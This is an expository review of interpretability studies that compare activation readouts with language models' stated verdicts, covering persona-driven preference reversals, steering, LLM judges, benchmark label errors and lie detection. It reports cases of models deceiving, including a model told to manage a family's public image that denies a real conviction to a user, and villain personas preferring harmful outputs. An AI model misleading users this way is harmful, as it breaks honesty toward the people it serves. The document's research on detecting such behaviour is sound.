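Instructions can reverse a model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues told the models to play a villain who enjoys cruelty, then supplied responses that fulfilled 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless rewrites of them. Without a persona, Gemma's readout scored the harmless versions higher by an average of 4.52. Under the villain persona, it scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15. The text encoder scored the harmless versions higher both times, by 3.23 without the persona and 1.01 with it.

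This reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the difference shrank but kept the same sign. At the end of the request, the text encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the preference readout did.

The researchers also measured Gemma's utilities under seven personas, including the default assistant. They trained a readout on each persona and applied it to the activations of the others. The assistant's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the villain's, but the assistant's readout predicted the villain's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. In all 42 pairs of training and active personas, the readout predicted the active persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

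The training persona's utilities serve as the dataset label here, and the readout predicts the played persona's utilities better than that baseline does. But as with the 1,000 invented items earlier, the readout's predictions can beat the baseline and still be closer to it than to the target. In the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant, they correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona the readout was trained on and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

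Transfer failed when Gilg and colleagues created a persona in Qwen by fine-tuning it to behave as a sadist, rather than by prompting it. Readouts fitted separately to the assistant and the sadist reached correlations of 0.94 and 0.71, but these fell to −0.10 and +0.05 when each readout was applied to the other's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the ordinary model's readout beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters. The difference could come from the model, its size or the kind of training.

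### Steering a choice

The preference direction could control Gemma's choices almost completely. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task's tokens at layer 23 and subtracted it from the other's. As they varied the strength and sign, the chance that Gemma chose the first of these tasks went from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the figures are exploratory.

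The same method hardly worked in Qwen, whose readout was more accurate. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering at a strength similar to that used in Gemma changed the chance of choosing the steered task by at most 0.06, and much stronger steering changed it by at most 0.17.

Removing the direction left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so those choices don't depend on it alone. New readouts fitted after the removal still predicted preferences on familiar topics but generalised poorly to unseen ones. The original direction is therefore the best single summary of preference across topics that the researchers found.

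A model's utility for an outcome also doesn't measure how much the model will do to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by asking seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Text written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better.

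### Judges that disagree with people

Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, examined 64 open models that can do this, including 50 that give verdicts on pairs of answers. Their most striking result comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. These are the rates of agreement with the human labels, averaged over the 50 judges where a judge is involved:

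| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders of the answers | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Readout trained on human labels | 84.6% |
| Same readout, after removing the influence of surface features | 68.6% |
| Same readout with surface features removed and labels shuffled | 50.7% |

The nine surface features included length, position and formatting. The 68.6% result shows that the activations contain information about human preferences beyond those features. A text encoder trained on the same labels, like the one in the preference study, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

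These averages also limit how well the readout could predict the judges' verdicts. The verdict differs from the label on 54.4% of pairs, while the readout differs from the label on only 15.4%. Even if all the readout's errors fell on pairs where verdict and label disagree, it would still match the label on 72% of those pairs (39.0 of the 54.4 percentage points). It could match the verdict on at most 61% of all pairs (the 45.6% where the verdict is right, plus the 15.4% where the readout is wrong). On this benchmark, a readout trained on human labels tracks the labels rather than the model's choice.

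### Where length predicts the label

The advantage over the verdict varied widely across eight benchmarks. The table orders them by how well a classifier that sees only the answers' lengths predicts the human label:

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
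| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

Where length barely predicts the label, the readout gains at most four points and sometimes loses accuracy. On RewardBench 2, length alone predicts the label better than the readout does. Mukherjee and Sitaram also fitted a smaller readout with one number per layer. Its gain over the judges' single-order verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the length classifier's accuracy.

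About two fifths of that gain comes from swapping the answers and averaging the verdicts, which requires no readout. On average across the eight benchmarks, single-order verdicts agreed with the human labels 57.7% of the time, verdicts averaged over both orders 62.5%, and the smaller readout 69.4%.

The researchers expected the readout to have no advantage when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the judge can't favour one answer over another for its length or position. They tested this on two sets of 80 human ratings in Indian languages, where the readout's correlations with the ratings were 0.017 and −0.053. The judges' own scores did no better, at −0.006 and 0.013, so the test can't show whether the judges expressed everything they had assessed or couldn't assess these answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram also cite earlier work by Lai and colleagues in which combining score information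 from several layers did improve agreement with human ratings of single answers.

### Relevance and the place to draw the line

Search engine developers now ask language models to judge how relevant a document is to a query. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) compared such judgments with readouts trained on human grades. They used six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 11,386 query-document pairs that people had graded from 0 to 3. They tested the readouts only on queries absent from the readouts' training data.

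The models used the scale very differently from people. Aya-Expanse-8B gave the top grade to 37.0% of documents, compared with 5.7% for the human assessors. This limits how well its verdicts can score on Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that the researchers used:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If any grade above 0 counts as relevant, people called 31.7% of documents relevant and Aya called 72.0% relevant. The two could therefore agree on at most 31.7% of documents as relevant and 28.0% as irrelevant, or 59.7% in total. Chance agreement at those rates is 41.9%, so Aya's kappa could be no higher than about 0.31. The same calculation gives a ceiling for each model:

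| Model | Called relevant | Kappa of verdicts | Ceiling at that rate | Kappa of readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 0.381 | 0.95 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 0.306 | 0.44 | 0.364 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.346 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.0% | 0.241 | 0.31 | 0.379 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.8% | 0.193 | 0.25 | 0.331 |

The readout's advantage over the verdicts is largest for Llama, Aya and Gemma. These three models labelled too many documents relevant, so their verdicts would have scored lower than the readouts even if the models had ranked every document perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B labelled about as many documents relevant as people did, and its verdicts scored higher than its readout.

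Bernardelle and colleagues describe a gap between what the models represent and what they express. Training on the human grades also fitted the readouts to where people draw the line between relevant and irrelevant, while the models' verdicts had no such adjustment. A model that applied a more lenient standard than people do, and accurately reported its judgments, would produce the same pattern. Using the same human labels to choose new cut-offs for the models' own grades would show how much of the gap remains.

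The readouts carried information beyond a single cut-off. Readouts trained in one language predicted relevance in others, though less well than readouts trained in those languages. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, ranking search systems by the readouts' labels usually gave an overall order closer to the official one than ranking them by the models' verdicts, but results were mixed at the top of the ranking.

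### Predicting a reversal

A judge may prefer answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. Human labels can't identify such pairs, because they record which answer is better and not whether the judge will change its mind. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, therefore used a self-label:

y = 1 if the judge's choice changes when the answers are swapped, and 0 if it doesn't

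Three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B judged 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31.5% to 50.4% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating 100 pairs in the original order changed none, so random variation doesn't explain the reversals.

The readout used only activations from the first run, taken just before the verdict. It predicted reversals with an AUROC ranging from 0.621 for Llama to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. An activation that determines the first verdict doesn't determine the second, so this prediction isn't circular in the way described earlier.

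The first verdict can still help predict the reversal. If a judge usually favours whichever answer comes first, a verdict for the second answer suggests that position didn't determine the choice. Shaik and colleagues therefore included the first verdict in their baseline, along with the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the logits of the two verdicts, and the answers' lengths. The readout beat this baseline by 0.062 to 0.113. When they compared only pairs with the same first verdict, the margin rose to 0.108–0.126, although Qwen3-8B's AUROC fell to 0.785.

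The readouts also worked on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench without refitting, with AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.853. Readouts trained on human preferences have carried over less easily. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a readout on seven of their benchmarks and applied it directly to the eighth, it beat the verdict in only one of eight cases.

A predicted reversal is a useful warning that the first verdict may be wrong. The first verdict matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time on pairs that didn't reverse, compared with 47% to 51% on pairs that did. When the verdict reverses, the judge has no single choice between the answers for a readout to predict. A readout trained on human labels can easily be more accurate than the verdict on these pairs without uncovering a hidden judgment.

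### Whether the judge knew better

A judge that picks the worse answer while its activations separate good answers from bad ones seems to have known better than it said. But a readout can match human labels even if the judge never assessed the answers as people do. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, one for how much better answer A follows the instruction than answer B, and one for how much more polished it is. Suppose also that the judge chooses A when

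0.2 × instruction + 0.8 × polish

is positive. If A follows the instruction better (+1) but is less polished (−1), the sum is −0.6 and the judge picks B. A readout trained on human labels can put all its weight on the first number and pick A every time. The model represented how well each answer followed the instruction, but it never concluded that A was better. The readout reached that conclusion with weights learned from people. If every training pair set the two numbers against each other, the readout could even succeed by favouring the less polished answer.

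One of Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments is evidence against the idea that the judges have a sound judgment hidden behind a bias. They removed the directions in the activations that carried length, which eliminated the judges' preference for longer answers but didn't improve agreement with the human labels. If that preference had been overriding correct judgments, agreement should have improved.

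Readouts fitted without human labels are stronger evidence that the model has a hidden judgment. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of each comparison, one ending with "Choice 1" as the better text and the other with "Choice 2". They subtracted one version's activations from the other's, removed the average difference, and took the direction along which the results varied most. Someone still has to decide which end of that direction means "better", but human labels aren't used to fit the readout's weights. In four families of models, this readout agreed with people more often than the models' prompted choices did, except in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

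Training on human labels usually raised agreement further, especially for subjective qualities such as coherence, but it also made the readouts more specific to their datasets. For example, two readouts from Llama-3.1-70B were trained on CaTeRS, a dataset about causes and the order of events, and tested on story endings. The one trained with human labels had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.71, while the label-free one scored 0.99. Across six datasets, most label-free directions were similar to each other, while most directions trained on human labels were close to perpendicular. This is what one would expect if the labels added each dataset's own standard to an assessment the model already made. As with contrast-consistent search, though, the label-free direction could also be tracking some other property, such as which answer most people would choose.

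Maiya and colleagues also trained both kinds of readout on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial parts. In Llama-3.1-70B, both lost accuracy, though on every part except one they lost less than the prompted verdicts did. This test gives better evidence of a hidden judgment than training on the adversarial pairs does, because a readout trained on ordinary pairs doesn't learn to favour the less polished answer.

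Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that the phrase "knew better" conflates. Information about the human preference is *recoverable* if a readout can predict the label from the activations. Activations are *influential* if changing them changes the verdict. Information is *used* if the judge relied on it to reach its verdict. They show that the information is recoverable and the activations are influential, but not that the judge used the information, and they avoid writing that a judge "knows" the right answer. Their interventions mostly copied whole activations between prompts or targeted length and position, so the changes in verdict may not have come from the information their readouts recovered. There was also almost no correlation (0.06) between how early in the network an intervention could change a judge's verdict and how much the readout gained.

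Experiments could test whether the readout detects a judgment that the model failed to express or applies a standard learned from people. Researchers could train a readout on the judge's own verdicts, using only ordinary pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, and then test it on misleading pairs. If its predictions matched people's choices rather than the judge's verdicts, its standard could not have come from human labels. Researchers could also steer the judge along the readout's direction. If the judge uses the information in that direction, steering should move its verdicts towards the better answer in either position, and removing the information should make previously correct verdicts wrong.

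A further test, modeled on the retraction experiments, would ask the judge to reconsider verdicts that people call wrong. A readout of the judge's own assessment should predict which of these verdicts it will withdraw. The human labels can't predict this, because they differ from the judge's verdict in every case.

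## What a disagreement between verdict and label can mean

Suppose the dataset label for a yes-or-no question is "no" and a model answers "yes". If the question has a right answer, exactly one of the label and the answer is wrong. A readout can help explain the mismatch, because it is evidence of whether the model also judged the answer to be yes.

### Six explanations

The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts when the label is "no" and the verdict is "yes". Every row except the last assumes that the readout tracks the model's judgment.

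| Explanation | Right answer | Model's judgment | Readout | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recheck the item without seeing the label or verdict |
| Contested item | Not settled | Yes, no or undecided | Either, often near its threshold | Have several people label it independently |
| Mistaken model | No | Yes | Yes | Confirm the label, then ask the model in other wordings |
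| Judgment badly expressed | No | No | No | Change the answer format or correct the threshold |
| Verdict against the judgment | No | No | No | Remove the pressure and ask again |
| Readout error | Yes or no | Yes or no | Opposite of the judgment | Test the readout on similar items with known answers |

A readout error can't cause a mismatch between verdict and label, but it can make one explanation for the mismatch look like another. Even an accurate readout can't distinguish between some explanations. It matches the verdict both when the label is wrong and when the model is mistaken, so researchers need evidence from outside the model to decide between them. It differs from the verdict both when the model expresses its judgment badly and when the model answers against its judgment, and researchers have to change the prompt to tell those apart.

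A wrong label can be hard to recognise. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts each one with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft). The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because the two roles use different chip routines that round numbers slightly differently. *HLE-Verified* changed it to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory. The original key describes what happens on real hardware, so it is wrong only if the question is about the theoretical rate.

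More checking may never settle a contested item, such as whether a rule against vehicles in a park forbids bicycles, a standard puzzle in legal philosophy. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) groups its questions by whether three annotators agreed, split two to one or gave three different answers, one of which was "unknown". Models tended to choose "unknown" on the same kinds of question as the annotators did. In most mismatches with individual annotators, the model seems to have chosen "unknown" rather than the opposite answer, a difference that a single yes-or-no label would hide.

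A model may be confident when it is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B answering that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. If the model judges 1942 to be correct, an accurate readout will match that verdict, and the model will probably repeat the date when someone rewords the question.

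The example of a badly expressed judgment comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026). They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. One valid conclusion was that an application builds successfully and a module is marked as tested. An invalid version swapped "application" and "module". The model answered YES to every conclusion, but a readout ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones made from the same words, with an AUROC of 0.897.

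The readout is the same when a model's verdict contradicts its own judgment, but in that case the prompt gives the model a reason to contradict it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) told a model to manage the public image of the Duggars, a family of American television personalities. The model answered yes when asked plainly whether Josh Duggar had been convicted and imprisoned in 2021. When a local man asked whether the rumours were true, it denied that there had ever been a conviction. A model that refuses a request it judges harmless isn't necessarily contradicting its judgment, because refusing is a decision about what to do, not a claim about harm.

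Readout errors are easy to miss when the readout works well on ordinary items. A readout trained only on affirmative statements can rank false negated statements above true ones, as happens in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. On a negated statement, its output could differ from the model's verdict even if that verdict matched the model's judgment.

### How training labels change the weight of a readout

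A readout trained on self-labels learns to predict the model's verdicts, including any that misstate its judgment, so it will often match the verdict even when the judgment differs. A readout trained on dataset labels does not have this tendency. If it matches the verdict on an item where the verdict and label differ, that is stronger evidence that the model judged the item that way.

The strength of the evidence is a ratio: how often the readout sides with the verdict when the judgment matches it, divided by how often it does so when the judgment doesn't. Here are some invented rates for disagreement items:

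| Readout trained on | Sides with verdict when judgment matches it | Sides with verdict when judgment differs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Self-labels | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |

Suppose that, before seeing the readout, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the judgment matches the verdict. If the readout trained on dataset labels agrees with the verdict, that probability rises to 83%. If the readout trained on self-labels agrees with it, the probability rises to only 61%.

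When the readout agrees with the dataset label instead, the one trained on self-labels is the stronger evidence. The readout trained on dataset labels agrees with the label 90% of the time when the model's judgment differs from its verdict and 50% of the time when they match, a ratio of 1.8. For the readout trained on self-labels, the rates are 40% and 5%, a ratio of 8. Each readout is stronger evidence when it disagrees with the kind of label it was trained on.

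This holds only if the readout is informative about the judgment. A readout with random outputs also contradicts its training labels, but equally often for every judgment, so its ratio is 1. The training items matter too. Lu trained readouts on dataset labels, but only for answers where the label matched the verdict. Those labels were therefore also self-labels, so the readouts could not be treated as independent of the verdicts.

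A readout trained on dataset labels doesn't reliably reveal wrong labels either. Scattered errors in the training labels largely average out, so the readout may still give the right answer on a mislabelled item. But if annotators made the same mistake throughout the dataset, the readout can learn the mistake and give the same wrong answer as the label.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

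Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, were the first to classify mismatches between readouts and answers. Earlier studies had found that readouts were slightly more accurate than models' answers, and some researchers had concluded that the models "lie". The paper's opening example is the question "Is Sting a police officer?" Sting is a musician who sang with the band the Police. The model gave a high probability to "yes", while a readout of its activations favoured "no".

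They distinguished three ways in which a readout could beat the answers:

- In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the readout is unsure.
- In *deception*, the answer is confidently wrong and the readout is confidently right.
- In *heterogeneity*, the answers are better on some questions and the readout on others, and the readout's questions are more numerous.

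Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" for consistency with earlier work, but they didn't mean that the models intended to mislead. Their definition also covers a model that expresses its judgment badly.

They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK). The model's answer was the option to which it gave the higher probability. The readout was a logistic regression on the final layer's last activation, trained on question-answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect. They also combined the two:

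p = λ · p_readout + (1 − λ) · p_answer

They chose λ on 500 validation examples. The table gives the accuracy of each method, with a dash where combining them brought no improvement:

| Dataset | Model | Answer | Readout | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
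| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the readouts' advantage came from better calibration: their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. GPT-J's readouts were well calibrated on all three datasets, but its answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Suppose a model has almost no information about a group of questions. It might assign its answers 95% probability and be right half the time, while a readout assigns its own answers 55% and is right 55% of the time. The readout is more accurate, even though the model has no confident judgment that it failed to express.

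On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the readout wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Combining the answer and the readout improved results on SciQ, which also suggests that each contained information the other lacked. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many readout errors. The models' answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt could substantially change the pattern.

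The comparison also favoured the readouts because they had training examples and the prompted models had none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's readout by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the readout was 1.7 points better on BoolQ. Because they measured correctness against the dataset labels, their classification has no category for wrong labels or contested items.

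### When the answer threshold is wrong

Later work supports the view that most mismatches aren't deception, but it gives more weight to failures of expression. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B about 600 valid and 600 invalid conclusions, it answered YES every time. A readout trained on validity labels had an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of argument absent from its training data, versus 0.759 for a word-overlap baseline.

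Most of that information was already in the model's output. The margin (the logit for YES minus the logit for NO) ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and here the margins were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Fitting one new threshold, always on kinds of argument other than the one being tested, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked about as well and needed no labels. Four worked examples in the prompt moved the centre of the margins almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82%.

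The margin therefore provides a test that Liu and colleagues didn't have:

- If the margin ranks the items well but the verdicts don't, the threshold is wrong and correcting it should repair the verdicts.
- If the readout ranks them well but the margin doesn't, the output fails to express information that the activations contain.
- If neither ranks them well, there is no sign of a hidden judgment.

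When the task was to follow a long path through a grid, the margin scored 0.54 and the readout 0.58, which suggests that the model had not computed the answers. On short paths, the margin scored 0.59 and the readout 0.70, so a new threshold on the margin could not have recovered all the information about the answers in the activations.

Threshold errors don't explain every reported gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how often readouts and scores based on output probabilities rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. Across three models, the readouts measured more knowledge than any output score, with an average relative gap of 40%. Moving a threshold can't change a ranking, so it can't close that gap. Villuri and colleagues raise another objection to studies of freely written answers. In their test, ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness on new data at least as well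 as readouts did.

A threshold correction can't help when the model uses the wrong symbol for its judgment. In that case, researchers have to change the answer format, as Jang and colleagues did with negated questions and reversed answer words.

### Finding wrong labels

Recent benchmark audits use models' answers to find suspicious labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They reasoned that stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones, and that the opposite pattern suggests the label is wrong.

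They extended the formula for student ability and problem difficulty given earlier. The chance that a model of ability θ matches the label is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The weakest models match the label with probability c and the strongest with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, where P falls towards zero as ability rises. They flagged the item if the version with d = 0 fitted better.

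Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong labels. In one, the preferred answer to a question about Japanese business etiquette contains the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from mechanical labelling rules or older datasets. Some items had duplicate options or answers that depended on a convention.

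The check wasn't independent of the method, because GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models shared a misconception, they would cause an item to be flagged and then confirm the flag. Land and Bikel treated all the labels in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as correct, because judging them requires expert knowledge.

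A verdict that matches a label doesn't prove the label right. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels detected in a benchmark, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned the model too closely to it.

Human experts made the final decisions for *HLE-Verified*, with help from models. Many of GPT-5.2's confident "mistakes" came from errors in the benchmark. On items whose question or answer the experts revised, its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 63 to 28.

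Other auditors could not settle every case. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark about long documents, looks for errors among questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on. In about 95 cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but the auditors could not prove the key wrong and left it unchanged. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between answers. At least one of two other models agreed on 118 of them, and both agreed on 38. The three models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong, so many of these items may be contested rather than mislabelled.

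In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models on multiple-choice questions and flagged 140 items for possible label problems. They warn that when all seven models agree on an answer that differs from the key, this justifies a review but isn't evidence of an error, since the models may lack the same knowledge or misread the question the same way. Of the three GPQA items they checked by hand, one probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

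Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer differed from the answer key 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every person who ran the test. Some of the key's answers may be wrong, but part of the agreement came from the order of the options, which has nothing to do with the right answer.

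### Errors that models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

For example, if each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both models accept the same 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both accept the same 8.5%.

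One study compared the yes-or-no outputs of 15 open models with readouts trained on truth labels, using five datasets. After the outputs were adjusted to accept as many claims as the readouts did, both outputs in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of readouts. The readouts did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were not more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs.

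Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. The correlation between difference-of-means readouts fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both readouts accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic readouts, that rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. For example, exactly one of the claims "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those ten both also accept the true one. We can tell from the contradictions that they share at least six errors. In each of the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone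 whether the claim both models accept is true or false.

The same check helps explain a single model's verdict. If the model accepts both claims, that suggests a bias towards "yes", while accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one suggests a mistaken judgment. Readouts trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradict themselves, so the check misses more of their errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which of the claims that both models accepted were false. A detector trained on these claims reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset. Ordinary truth readouts did better, at 0.90, and using both models' activations was no better than using one model's. On unfamiliar datasets, the detector's average fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of readout, and in some cases it ranked true and false claims backwards. Readouts therefore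 help most when the new claims resemble their training data.

A second model can also help detect errors without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty sometimes predicted errors better. If the second model assigns the answer a low probability, that is a reason to suspect a mistake, but a high probability doesn't rule one out because both models may make the same mistake.

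### When a false statement counts as a lie

A false statement isn't a lie if the model believes it, so Hopkins and colleagues tried to establish separately what the model believed. They asked it a question in a neutral context and recorded the answer, then asked again with a reason to answer differently, such as a role or a threat. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a candidate lie. In some settings they followed up by asking the model whether it was sure.

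The dataset contains about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. Many were at first labelled by signs such as a changed answer, but an answer can also change by chance when the prompt includes a hint about the user's opinion. GPT-5 therefore reviewed the candidates using the correct answers and other background information, which changed about 25% of the labels. In tests of whether models judged a message differently when told it was their own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

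A model can give conflicting answers without being dishonest. It may not have access to what caused its answer. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models to choose the option marked with a star. The models then justified wrong choices without mentioning the star, but the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that option. A model may also change an uncertain answer reflexively, or hold different beliefs while playing a role.

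A model's answer to a neutral question shows what it can say when nothing pushes it towards a different answer, not what it judged when it made a false statement. The retraction study found that a model can give a wrong answer and contradict it in a separate conversation, apparently without registering the mistake when it made it. A readout taken at the moment of the false statement could provide evidence of what the model judged then, provided that the readout's training labels didn't come from the same uncertain classification of lies.

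### One item through the tests

Researchers can run the tests in order on the question about Sting. They should check the label first, because if it is wrong, the model has made no mistake to explain. A reviewer who sees neither the label nor the verdict finds that Sting was a schoolteacher before he became a musician and was never a police officer, so the label "no" is right. The results that follow are invented.

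Five people answer the question independently and all say no, so the item isn't contested and the verdict "yes" is wrong. The model's judgment may or may not have been wrong too.

For the police question, a readout trained on dataset labels gives "no". This is only weak evidence because it matches the labels the readout was trained on. The readout might also have learned to give "no" whenever a question asks if a musician has had another job. One test of this is the question "Was Sting ever a schoolteacher?", for which the readout gives "yes". A readout trained on the model's own verdicts also gives "no" for the police question. This is stronger evidence because it contradicts the verdicts that readout was trained on.

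The margin between "yes" and "no" for this question is +1.2, so the model answers yes. But over a set of questions whose right answers are half yes and half no, the median margin is +2.0. The margin for Sting is 0.8 below that median, so using the median as the threshold changes the verdict to "no". The model also answers yes to "Is it false that Sting is a police officer?", which fits a bias towards "yes".

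The prompt gave the model no role to play and no reason to mislead. When asked in a new conversation what Sting does for a living, the model answers that he is a musician. The best explanation is that it expressed its judgment badly. If the margin had been +3.5 and both readouts had given "yes", it would have been more likely that the model was mistaken, perhaps because Sting's name had appeared so often beside the word "Police" in its training data that it classified him as a police officer.
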